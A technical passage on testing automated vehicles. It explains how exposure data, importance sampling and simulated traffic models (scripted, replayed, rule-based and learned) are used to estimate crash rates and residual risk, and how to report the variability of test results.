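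No merge happens at exactly 5 m, so each cell has to represent a range of gaps, such as 0 to 10 m for the first row and 10 to 20 m for the second. At 5 m/s² the vehicle needs a gap of 6.3 m, so it avoids some of the collisions counted for the 5 m cell. At 8 m/s² it needs 10.9 m, so a few merges in the 15 m cell also end in a collision. If that cell had an exposure of 20 per million, spread evenly over its 10 m, it would add 1.8 failures per million, more than the 5 m cell beside it. The tester should therefore locate the boundary between passing and failing precisely in the cells that are common in traffic, even if they passed.

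In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report graded test results and a crash rate for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of 14 graded tests of driving skills. In the tests it failed, the share of runs ending in a collision ranged from 2.6 per cent (turning left across traffic) to 79 per cent (a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk). They separately estimated its crash rate at 0.003 per mile.

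The collision percentages depend on how many hard cases the testers chose. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), selects graded cases for coverage and difficulty and doesn't use them to estimate a crash rate. For cut-ins, it calculates the braking each case requires and compares it with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. It leaves out the trivial and impossible cases and samples the hardest of the rest most densely.

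### How rare the levels are

Exposures usually come from recordings of ordinary traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp took their events from the highD drone recordings. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021), highD contains a little over 16 hours of motorway traffic around Cologne, in which about 110,000 vehicles covered a total of 44,500 km. Few events in these recordings are even moderately severe.

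| Event | All recorded | Kept for the replay experiment | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle slows | 20,351 | 482 with deceleration above 2 m/s² | 2.4% |
| Cut-in | 2,992 | 362 by a slower vehicle with headway under 2 s | 12% |
| Cut-out | 3,069 | 819 revealing a vehicle slower than the follower | 27% |

The mildest braking in the example grid is 2 m/s², so all three braking levels fall in about the hardest 2.4 per cent of lead-vehicle braking. De Gelder and Op den Camp excluded the last 100 m of each vehicle's path, which leaves about 33,500 km of driving. Over that distance, a driver would encounter a lead vehicle braking harder than 2 m/s² about once every 70 km.

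The recordings can't show exactly how rare the harshest level is. Even if none of the 20,351 events had reached 8 m/s², the true share could be as high as one in 6,800, at 95 per cent confidence. Tenbrock and colleagues also point out that highD contains no crashes, no lead vehicle braking to a standstill and little slow traffic.

A much larger collection comes from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where researchers fitted 98 cars with cameras that measured the distance to other vehicles. In these recordings, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, found 403,581 lane changes in which another vehicle moved in up to 75 m ahead. The gap was closing in 43 per cent of them, or about once every 7.6 miles. At the invented exposures, that many merges would include about four in the first failing cell of the example grid and probably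 none in the second.

### Fitting a distribution

Because the recordings contain so few severe events, testers usually fit a curve to the data and estimate the rare values from it. Zhao and colleagues fitted curves to the reciprocals of gap and time to collision, which puts dangerous events, with their small gaps and short times, in the upper tail. For the reciprocal of the gap, they chose a Pareto distribution from 17 standard curves. Its long tail makes very short gaps rare but not negligible.

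For the reciprocal of time to collision they chose the simpler exponential distribution. If its mean is λ, the share of closing cut-ins with a time to collision below τ is

$$P(\text{TTC}<\tau) = e^{-1/(\lambda\tau)}$$

Small errors in λ cause large errors in the estimated frequency of the most critical cut-ins. With λ = 0.05 per second, about one cut-in in 22,000 has a time to collision below 2 s, and about one in 490 million has one below 1 s. Raising λ by a fifth, to 0.06, makes cut-ins below 2 s five times as common and those below 1 s 28 times as common. Both values of λ might fit the ordinary cut-ins reasonably well.

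Time headway also has a skewed distribution and is often modelled with a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the headway follows a bell curve. If the median is 1.5 s and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, 15 per cent of headways are below 0.90 s, the value for the example grid's 25 m row, and 2 per cent are below 0.54 s, the value for the 15 m row. Only about one in 90,000 is below 0.18 s, the value for the 5 m row. In *Time headway distribution analysis of naturalistic road users based on aerial datasets*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) warn that the randomness of human drivers makes headway hard to represent accurately.

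The thousands of ordinary events mainly determine the shape of a single fitted curve, and the few severe ones hardly affect it. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) divided the range into pieces and fitted a separate distribution to each. On the same lane changes, this was more accurate than a single curve. The piecewise method still needs some events in the last piece, and every method extrapolates beyond the most severe recorded event.

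### Why the parameters must be fitted together

Multiplying separate exposures for each parameter is correct only if the parameters are independent. In the Michigan recordings, gap and time to collision were nearly independent at a given speed, so gap and closing speed can't be. With a time to collision of 5 s, a 10 m gap means a closing speed of 2 m/s and a 50 m gap means 10 m/s. A tester who fitted gap and closing speed separately would also generate a 10 m gap closing at 10 m/s, which is 1 s from a collision, while both recorded events were 5 s from one.

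Zhao and colleagues found that time to collision tends to be longer when the vehicle changing lanes is travelling faster, so they let λ vary with that vehicle's speed. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior Analysis under Typical Normal Cut-In Scenarios* (2019) also reports a roughly linear relationship between headway and relative speed.

The example grid requires data on how often each combination of merging distance and braking intensity occurs, which is harder to find. Drivers who cut in close are probably more likely than others to brake hard, because they often squeeze in behind slow traffic. The tester should therefore count merges followed by braking as a single type of event. Multiplying the share of close cut-ins by the share of hard braking would assume that the two are independent.

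Joint distributions need far more data than separate distributions for each parameter. Dividing each of four parameters into ten intervals gives 10,000 combinations, so the 2,992 cut-ins in highD would leave at least 70 per cent of those combinations empty.

### Drawing severe events more often

With a distribution in hand, the obvious method is to simulate merges at their natural frequencies and count the failures. To estimate a failure rate γ to within a fraction β, this needs about

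$$n = \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

runs, where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 11 failures per million and a precision of 20 per cent, that is 8.7 million runs, of which about 96 end in a collision.

Importance sampling draws the events from a different distribution q, in which severe events are common, and then corrects for having done so. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q:

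$$\gamma = \sum_x f(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The last expression is an average over events drawn from q, with each failure weighted by its real probability divided by its test probability. After n runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where I is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes.

Suppose the tester draws the nine example cells equally often. A collision in the cell with an exposure of 10 per million has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ (1/9), or 0.00009, and one in the other failing cell has a weight of 0.000009. In 900 runs, each cell comes up about 100 times. The weights of the 200 collisions add up to 0.0099, and dividing by 900 gives 11 per million again. About 625 runs are enough for the same 20 per cent precision, 14,000 times fewer than before. (With nine cells and a vehicle that always responds in the same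 way, the tester could simply run each cell once and add up the exposures. Sampling is for tests with too many combinations to run.)

The ideal q would contain only events that fail, in proportion to their natural frequencies. Every run would have a weight of exactly γ, so a single run would give γ. Building this q requires knowing γ already, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by simulating a batch of lane changes, shifting the distributions towards the ones that failed, and repeating this ten times.

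Importance sampling can give very wrong estimates if q rarely samples a cell where the vehicle fails. Suppose the test vehicle also fails in the mildest cell, which has an exposure of 2,000 per million, but the tester assumes that cell is harmless and draws it on average once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate is 2,011 per million. In 1,000 runs, the cell has a 90 per cent chance of never being drawn, in which case the estimate will be about 11 per million with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. If the cell is drawn once, that run has a weight of 20 and the estimate jumps to about 20,000 per million.

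A simple precaution is to draw some of the events, perhaps half, at their natural frequencies. With half, no weight can exceed 2, and the mildest cell comes up about once in 1,000 runs. The adaptive searches described earlier usually don't record the probability of choosing each event, so a tester can't weight the resulting failures to estimate a crash rate.

### From single lane changes to whole journeys

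Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo. They wanted to estimate the rates of crashes, injuries and conflicts (in which the test car came too close to the other vehicle), each to within 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence. Estimating the crash rate took 4,020 simulated miles instead of 47.1 million, a reduction by a factor of 11,700. The factor was 2,770 for conflicts and 18,600 for injuries.

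Much of that gain comes from leaving out uneventful driving. For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the gain comes from simulating only about 70 m of driving per lane change instead of the 7.6 miles between one closing cut-in and the next. An ordinary grid of cut-ins also leaves out the driving between them.

Longer journeys are harder because every decision by every surrounding vehicle is another random draw, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its draws. If each draw has a weight of either 0.8 or 1.2, the product after 100 draws can range from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 8 × 10⁷, so a few runs would dominate the estimate.

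Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by leaving most of the traffic unchanged. At each moment, their method estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to make a dangerous move and how likely that move is to cause a crash. It multiplies the two probabilities and changes the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest score. All other manoeuvres are drawn at their natural frequencies and keep a weight of 1. For the two vehicles tested, the method altered 1.7 and 1.5 per cent of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

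The second of these vehicles crashed in 4.6 per cent of the 400 m runs in the altered traffic. In ordinary simulated traffic it crashed about once in 1.5 million miles, so the unweighted rate was nearly 300,000 times too high. After weighting, the crash rates in the altered traffic matched those in ordinary simulated traffic for all five types of collision, within the precision of the experiment.

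Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained a neural network to choose the dangerous moves (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Crashes are so rare that the network learned almost nothing from ordinary training, so they discarded the moments when a crash was unlikely, which made up 99.3 per cent of the data in one experiment. One version of the training produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate. They could detect this because they had also run 234 million tests in unaltered traffic. A tester using the method to save time would not have run those tests.

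| Experiment | Runs in natural traffic | Accelerated runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2021, first vehicle | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Same study, second vehicle | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |
| Feng and colleagues, neural network, motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Same study, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 times |

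All four rows are for a precision of 30 per cent. The reduction depends on the vehicle as well as the method, because importance sampling helps most with vehicles that rarely crash. The two vehicles in the 2021 study were driving models, one built from standard traffic formulas and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Feng, Sun and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it.

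The 2026 Autoware study used this approach on a simulated urban circuit with junctions and roundabouts. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing and gave one crash per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. About 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would measure such a high rate to within 30 per cent, so acceleration isn't really needed. Importance sampling would matter much more for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, because the same measurement would take about 10 million miles.

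Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of the other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. But the laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one, Autoware replanned its path around a car entering a roundabout and then got stuck.

### Crashes that the recordings don't contain

These studies describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in the unaltered simulated traffic. Whether they also equal the crash rate on the road depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

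In the 2021 study, for example, the simulated drivers could brake no harder than 4 m/s². Speeds and gaps in the simulation closely matched the recordings, but the two harsher braking levels of the example grid could never occur. Importance sampling can't correct for this, because an event with a natural probability of zero also has a weight of zero.

Recordings of normal driving contain few or no crashes, so a model fitted to them may produce too few. Liu and colleagues add human error by giving every simulated driver a small probability, at each step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types resembles police statistics. The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

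That agreement is less impressive than it looks, since they had tuned the model to crash statistics. It also doesn't show that the seconds before each crash are realistic. A model could produce the right number of rear-end collisions with distracted drivers who never brake, when many real drivers brake late. The test vehicle would then face unrealistic events. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that addresses this problem by retrieving real crash records that suit the current traffic scene and using them to guide the vehicles.

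Running more simulations can't make up for too little traffic data. If an exposure is estimated from three recorded events, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true exposure could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to three times as high. The confidence interval from importance sampling usually covers only the randomness of the simulation runs. A tester can include the uncertainty in the exposure by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values.

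### Other roads and changing traffic

Exposures from one place may be wrong in another. Feng, Yan and colleagues used only dry, daylight motorway driving at 72 to 144 km/h from a programme based in one Michigan city, and highD covers a few stretches of motorway near Cologne. Changing the exposures doesn't require new runs. If the two failing cells of the example grid are five times as common in another country, the failure rate there is 55 per million. Testers should therefore publish each cell's result separately from its exposure, so that others can substitute their own traffic data. The substitution works only if the original tests include the events that matter in the new place.

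A vehicle's exposure to an event also depends on how the vehicle itself is driven. In the road study by Stapel and colleagues, short headways on the quieter motorway were about seven times as frequent in manual driving as with the automation on. Exposures recorded from human drivers would greatly overstate how often that automation follows so closely.

However, longer gaps may attract more cut-ins. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, examined this using recordings of thousands of vehicles in the United States. They treated each human-driven vehicle as if it were automated, with the same motion but a much shorter reaction time, and argue that it could keep the human driver's gaps and still be safe. Recorded exposures suit such a vehicle better than a more cautious one, because the surrounding drivers have no new gap to respond to.

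Suppose a cautious vehicle meets twice as many merges per mile, but the share of merges in the failing cells falls by half. It then has 5.5 failures per million merges instead of 11, but the same number of failures per mile. A tester who reports only failures per merge would conclude that caution had halved the risk. Drivers may also learn over time that automated vehicles always give way, and start merging in front of them more aggressively. Recordings made before those vehicles were on the road cannot include this change in behavior.

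### Estimating residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a manufacturer has taken its safety measures. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, requires manufacturers to evaluate it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the risk in a single scenario, which staged tests measure, from the average risk that a system poses to society. Exposure connects the two. If the test vehicle meets m_k events of type k per mile and fails in a share γ_k of them, its total failure rate per mile is

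$$R = \sum_k m_k\,\gamma_k$$

With one merge every 20 miles, 11 failures per million merges would add 0.55 collisions per million miles. This is lower than Michigan's 3.0 crashes per million miles for human drivers, but that figure includes every type of crash. Adding up the rates for all tested events is still likely to give too low a total, because it leaves out any type of event that nobody thought to test.

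Field driving can expose such events. The standard's example is an automatic emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, which it must not do more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the calculation is the same as Kalra and Paddock's for miles without a death. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets a limit of one event per million miles takes 3 million miles without unintended braking, or 4.7 million miles if it happens once. Independence is a strong assumption. A system that brakes under a particular bridge may do so on every trip, and a fleet that never uses that road won't discover the fault however far it drives.

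Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the published methods for reducing this distance. They found gaps in the argument or other serious weaknesses in every method, and concluded that none could fully replace field testing. For Level 3 systems, a draft ISO document suggests about as much real-world driving as for current Level 2 systems. This is a practical compromise, because deriving the distance from the acceptable risk in the same way as for Level 2 would make it too long to be feasible.

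## Scripted motion and the variability of real drivers

A tester may know how often cars merge 15 m ahead and brake at 5 m/s², but drivers do this in different ways. One brakes evenly, another stamps on the pedal and then eases off, and a third starts to move over, notices the test vehicle and goes back. A scripted event replaces them all with one car that moves the same way every time.

That regularity makes the results of a graded set easy to interpret. If the test vehicle avoids a collision at 15 m but not at 5 m, and the merging car moved identically in both runs, the distance explains the difference. However, the result applies to only one version of the manoeuvre.

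The other vehicles in a simulation can replay a recording, obey driving rules or follow a model learned from traffic. These methods allow more variety than a fixed script, but each introduces its own errors.

### How lead vehicles moved before real crashes

Studies of rear-end crashes commonly assume that the lead vehicle braked at a constant rate. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation*, found little evidence for this assumption and checked it against recordings made by the lead vehicle, whose own sensors had measured its speed. Of the 303 usable events, 49 were US crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. The other 83 crashes and 171 near-crashes came from the volunteer project that Olleja and colleagues also used.

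Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to each car's speed over the last five seconds, with each line representing a period of constant acceleration or braking. They gave more weight to the moments near impact. They then combined the 132 crashes with 82 near-crashes in which the lead vehicle had moved similarly, and weighted the events to represent US crashes from minor to severe.

| Lead vehicle in the last five seconds | Share of events |
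|---|---|
| Stood still | 25.5% |
| Kept one rate of acceleration or braking, sometimes until it reached a steady speed | 20.7% |
| Changed to harder braking or weaker acceleration | 33.5% |
| Changed to gentler braking or stronger acceleration | 20.3% |

Of the vehicles that were moving, 72 per cent changed their rate of deceleration, so a script with constant deceleration fits at most 28 per cent of them.

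Most of these vehicles were also slow, with an average speed of only 2 m/s at impact. The data are therefore better evidence of how braking changes over time than of how hard vehicles brake on a motorway.

The order of the braking stages can change a verdict. Suppose three merging cars all slow from 100 to 60 km/h in 2.2 s, an average of 5 m/s². One brakes evenly, and the others switch between 2 and 8 m/s² halfway through. The idealised test vehicle, which reacts in 0.75 s and brakes at 6 m/s², needs these gaps:

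| Braking of the merging car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s², then 2 m/s² | 10.0 m |
| 5 m/s² throughout | 6.3 m |
| 2 m/s², then 8 m/s² | 2.6 m |

From a merging distance of 5 m, the test vehicle avoids the car that brakes hard late and hits the other two.

Late braking is the easiest case only if the test vehicle responds to the gentle stage. If its reaction time starts when the hard stage begins, it needs 14.9 m, more than in any other case. Performance model 1 in UN Regulation No. 157 would react this late because it does not respond to braking of up to 5 m/s².

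Testers can generate such profiles from data instead of inventing them, as Wu and colleagues did when they produced 10,000 synthetic ones. A follow-up paper, *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024), added starting speeds, following distances and a model of a following driver who sometimes looks away, and produced 5,000 synthetic crashes. It also used reconstructions of German injury crashes, but these are weak evidence of how a driver actually braked because they rely on evidence from the scene and eyewitnesses.

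Both studies treat the lead vehicle's motion as mostly independent of the vehicle behind. That seems reasonable when the lead driver is braking for a queue, but more doubtful when the driver has just merged and can see the test vehicle close behind.

### Lane changes that build up, pause or stop

Scripts usually simplify sideways motion too. A car scripted to move sideways at a constant 1 m/s takes about 0.4 s to get 0.375 m off centre, where performance model 1 starts its timing. It reaches the test vehicle's path after moving 1.6 m, which takes 1.6 s. That leaves 1.2 s of warning, just longer than the model's delay of 1.15 s.

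A real car has to build up its sideways speed. Suppose that speed rises steadily until the car is halfway across a 3.5 m lane change and then falls, still averaging 1 m/s. The car is 0.375 m off centre after 0.8 s and in the way after 1.7 s. This leaves only 0.9 s of warning, so the model starts braking about 0.3 s after the car has entered its path.

Alms and colleagues tested sideways speeds up to 3 m/s. A car that averaged 3 m/s over this smooth lane change would need a sideways acceleration of about 10 m/s², slightly more than tyres can normally provide, whereas a car that only peaked at 3 m/s would need 2.6 m/s². A test specification should therefore state whether its sideways speed is an average or a peak.

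Hesitation can remove the conflict. In the earlier example with a 15 m gap and a test vehicle 40 km/h faster, if neither car changes its forward speed, their sides touch at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. If the other driver pauses for 0.7 s partway across, the test vehicle gets past first.

An abandoned lane change instead tests whether the vehicle can get ready to slow down without braking too hard. An emergency stop for a car that is already returning to its lane could endanger the traffic behind, so the tester should record how hard the vehicle braked as well as whether it avoided a collision.

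A real merging driver may also yield, unlike the one in the regulation's cut-in. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, normally adjusts the speeds of both vehicles to help a lane change succeed. Alms and colleagues switched this feature off for their tests because the merging distance would otherwise depend partly on how the two vehicles adjusted to each other.

### When a recording stops being valid

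Replaying a recording preserves the uneven braking and hesitation that a script leaves out, but the replayed cars can't react to the test vehicle.

Suppose the recorded car drove at 100 km/h with another car 15 m behind it, and the test vehicle slows to 90 km/h. The car behind keeps to its recorded speed, closes the gap at 2.8 m/s and hits the test vehicle after 5.4 s. *SimNet* (2021) classed rear-end collisions of this kind as false positives. A recorded merge can fail in a similar way if the test vehicle is 10 m further forward than the recorded car was, because it may partly occupy a gap that was safe in the recording.

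In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of letting traffic react. They ran four automated driving systems in reconstructions of recorded city scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive vehicles, for a total of 656 pairs of runs. The reactive vehicles followed their recorded paths and speeds until something blocked them, then braked.

| Runs with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
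|---|---|---|
| Test vehicle not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Test vehicle at fault | 113 | 139 |

Under replay, 98 per cent of the collisions that weren't the test vehicle's fault were rear-end. Only 6 per cent of them followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so sudden stops can't explain most of them. The rise in at-fault collisions could be due to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their reactive traffic matches real driving, so the count of 9 remaining collisions may be too low.

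*ReactSim-Bench* tested more extreme departures, in 2,636 scenarios where the automated vehicle changed its timing, direction or position in the road. In 83 per cent of them, replay caused at least one collision with the automated vehicle. The researchers chose scenarios in which the new path would create a conflict, so this isn't a general failure rate.

Replaying recorded motion is hardest to justify for vehicles behind the test vehicle and for drivers choosing a gap to merge into. Testers who replay such events should report how far the test vehicle was from the recorded position at the time of any collision.

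### Driving rules and the SUMO study

A rule-based driver calculates its acceleration from its speed and the traffic around it. Li and colleagues' reactive vehicles used a common example, the Intelligent Driver Model:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap and s* the gap the driver wants. When both cars travel at the same speed, s* is a small standing distance plus the speed times the desired headway.

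Rules like this describe steady following well but can overreact to a merge. With a desired speed of 120 km/h, a standing distance of 2 m, a headway of 1.5 s and a = 1 m/s², the desired gap at 100 km/h is 44 m. If a car merges 15 m ahead at the same speed, the formula gives braking of 8 m/s². At 5 m it gives 76 m/s², which no car can achieve. Many human drivers would ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow.

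SUMO has a different problem. Alms and colleagues used its adaptive cruise control model as the test vehicle in the cut-ins from UN Regulation No. 157, and compared it with four other driver models. The distances ranged from 0 to 60 m, and these are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

| Driver model | Speeds up to 60 km/h | Speeds of 70 to 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| CCHDM | 25.5% | 26.9% |
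| Reg157 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| FSM | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| RSS | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| SUMO | 3.3% | 9.9% |

SUMO had the fewest collisions, which is a mismatch because the aim was to reproduce the regulation's results. Alms and colleagues give two reasons. SUMO's drivers have no true reaction time and normally respond at every simulation step. They also detect a lane change as soon as it begins, however slowly the other car is moving sideways. As a result, SUMO avoided every collision beyond a certain starting distance, whatever the other car's sideways speed.

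Making SUMO's simulated driver decide only every 0.75 s imitates a delay. Lengthening that interval increased the distance at which collisions still happened. The interval isn't the same as a reaction time, because each decision still uses almost current information. Alms and colleagues left this setting out of the comparison with the other models.

The same weakness affects SUMO when it is used to generate surrounding traffic. A simulated following car that responds instantly will avoid crashes that sudden braking could cause on a real road, so the simulation may hide the danger that an overcautious test vehicle creates.

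Rules do keep simulated traffic stable. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, ran SUMO and two learned models for 60 seconds from recorded starting points. SUMO's collision rate was 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for SMART, a leading learned model, and 25 per cent for TrafficBots. SUMO's vehicles also left the road least often. However, Liang notes that SUMO can't reproduce swerves, three-point turns or drivers who edge forward to signal their intentions.

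### What learned traffic models get right

Learned models use patterns from large collections of recorded traffic to predict how each road user will move next. Many work like language models but predict short pieces of movement instead of words. In the usual benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a model receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark then uses those versions to calculate how probable the real outcome was.

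On the 2025 leaderboard, the highest score in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) was 0.7858, for their own model SMART-R1. Assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity scores 0.3985, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). The total is a weighted average of ten parts:

| What the score compares | Weight | SMART-R1 |
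|---|---|---|
| Whether a collision occurs | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Whether a road user leaves the road | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Distance to the edge of the road | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.98 |

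Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score 1 on speed, because the same starting situation can lead to many plausible speeds. Speed and acceleration matter most in a braking test, but together they make up only a tenth of the total score. Raising the acceleration score from 0.41 to 0.61 would add 0.01 to the total, more than twice the difference between the first and eighth models in Pei and colleagues' comparison. A tester choosing a model for braking events should look at the separate scores, not just the total.

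The rules also change from year to year, so scores from different years aren't comparable. SMART scored 0.751 under the 2024 rules, while a slightly smaller version scored 0.781 under the 2025 rules.

A larger problem for testing is that the learned model also controls the automated vehicle in this benchmark, so it never has to respond to a vehicle it doesn't control. *ReactSim-Bench* measured the effect by counting the vehicles that collided with the automated vehicle through their own fault. There were 0.013 per scenario when SMART controlled every vehicle, and 0.142, about eleven times as many, when the automated vehicle followed its own path. That was still far below the 0.98 under replay.

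Models with higher realism scores didn't always react better. CATK, a refined version of SMART, scored higher on realism but had slightly more of these collisions when the automated vehicle chose its own path. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found a similar conflict. A version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755. Simulated drivers that had learned largely by driving with copies of themselves scored 0.725, but they collided less and completed more journeys.

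Learned models can also break basic traffic rules. In one of Liang's examples, SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and caused several collisions. Such failures may be rare, but a single one can ruin a test event.

Control is another weakness. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reports that models without direct controls dominate the top of the leaderboard, and that its own controllable model scored 0.7145. A tester who needs a car to merge exactly 15 m ahead may have to accept less realistic traffic or script that car separately.

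### Keeping the event fixed and varying the rest

The tester can combine these methods by scripting the core event and letting the other traffic react. In the example grid, the merging car would follow a script from the start of its lane change until it had slowed to 60 km/h, while the cars behind and beside the test vehicle responded to it. Every test vehicle would then face the same merge without replayed cars driving into the back of it.

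A reactive car may still occupy the space that the merging car needs. The tester can leave that space empty at the start, or discard blocked runs and report how many there were. The tester should also count collisions from behind separately, because they depend heavily on how quickly the following driver reacts.

*ECoSim* (2026) offers another way to do this, by steering chosen vehicles inside learned traffic with a sketched path, a numerical code or a text instruction. In its main tests of control, the instructions came from what the vehicles had actually done, so the results show how well the model follows realistic instructions rather than much more unusual ones, such as braking at 8 m/s² just after merging 5 m ahead.

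Testers can also add variation within each cell by fixing the merging distance and average braking and drawing everything else at random, such as the order of the braking stages, the delay before braking and the sideways motion. Liang did something similar with SUMO, drawing each driver's reaction time, preferred gap and braking from set distributions and running every scene 32 times. From the same start, one car stopped for a yellow light in some runs and drove through it in others.

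It helps to use the same simulated drivers in every cell. If driver 7 always pauses before braking, that habit affects all nine cells of the example grid and can't explain a difference between them. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a simulator's random draws, makes this repeatable. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) used fixed seeds to give different types of simulated pedestrian the same starting positions, with five runs of 100 tests for each group. A seed doesn't fix how pedestrians or drivers move if they react to the test vehicle, because their motion also depends on what that vehicle does.

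Whether the other driver yields changes what the test vehicle has to do, so it is better to treat it as a separate level than as random variation. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes traffic models that can be cautious or aggressive. At a junction, the cautious vehicles waited and the aggressive ones went first. A tester could run each merge once with each kind of driver and report the results side by side.

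Some runs should be exact repeats, because simulators and driving software can give different results under identical conditions. When Li and colleagues repeated their runs with nothing changed, the collision outcome differed in 5.1 per cent of episodes for one driving system and 6.1 per cent for another. In such a simulator, a change in 5 per cent of outcomes after a software update is not evidence that the update had any effect.

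### Reporting the spread within a cell

The idealised test vehicle shows how much a single scripted run can miss. Suppose the merging car slows to 60 km/h in two equal stages, and the tester varies the braking in each stage while keeping the average fixed. In the cells with average braking of 5 m/s², the versions are spread evenly from 2 m/s² then 8 m/s² to the reverse. In the 8 m/s² cells, tyre grip limits the range to between 6.2 m/s² then 9.8 m/s² and the reverse.

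| Cell | Run with constant braking | Varied runs that collide | Smallest gap in varied runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, 5 m/s² | collision | 67% | up to 2.4 m |
| 5 m, 8 m/s² | collision | 100% | none |
| 15 m, 5 m/s² | avoided by 8.7 m | 0% | 5.0 to 12.4 m, median 8.7 m |
| 15 m, 8 m/s² | avoided by 4.1 m | 0% | 3.2 to 5.0 m, median 4.1 m |

With constant braking, both cells in the 5 m row count as collisions, but in the varied runs the test vehicle avoids a third of the cars braking at an average of 5 m/s². Whether a reference driver could avoid the collision also depends on the version, so the tester should run the reference model on every version, not just once per cell.

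The share of runs that end in a collision should be reported with the number of runs. If 13 of 20 varied runs end in a collision, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share is about 41 to 85 per cent.

For a measured outcome such as the smallest gap, the report should give the difference between two cells along with the spread inside each. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within the cells and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of independent runs, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

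$$(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

In the 15 m row, the average gaps at 5 m/s² and 8 m/s² differ by 4.6 m, with standard deviations of 2.1 m and 0.5 m respectively. With 20 runs per cell, the interval for the difference is 4.6 ± 1.0 m. Harder braking clearly affects the gap, but so does braking style, since the gaps within the 5 m/s² cell range over 7.4 m. If the same simulated drivers appear in both cells, the tester should calculate the difference for each driver and base the interval on the spread of those differences.

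Exact repeats don't count as new drivers. With m versions of an event, each run r times, the standard error of a cell's average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mr}}$$

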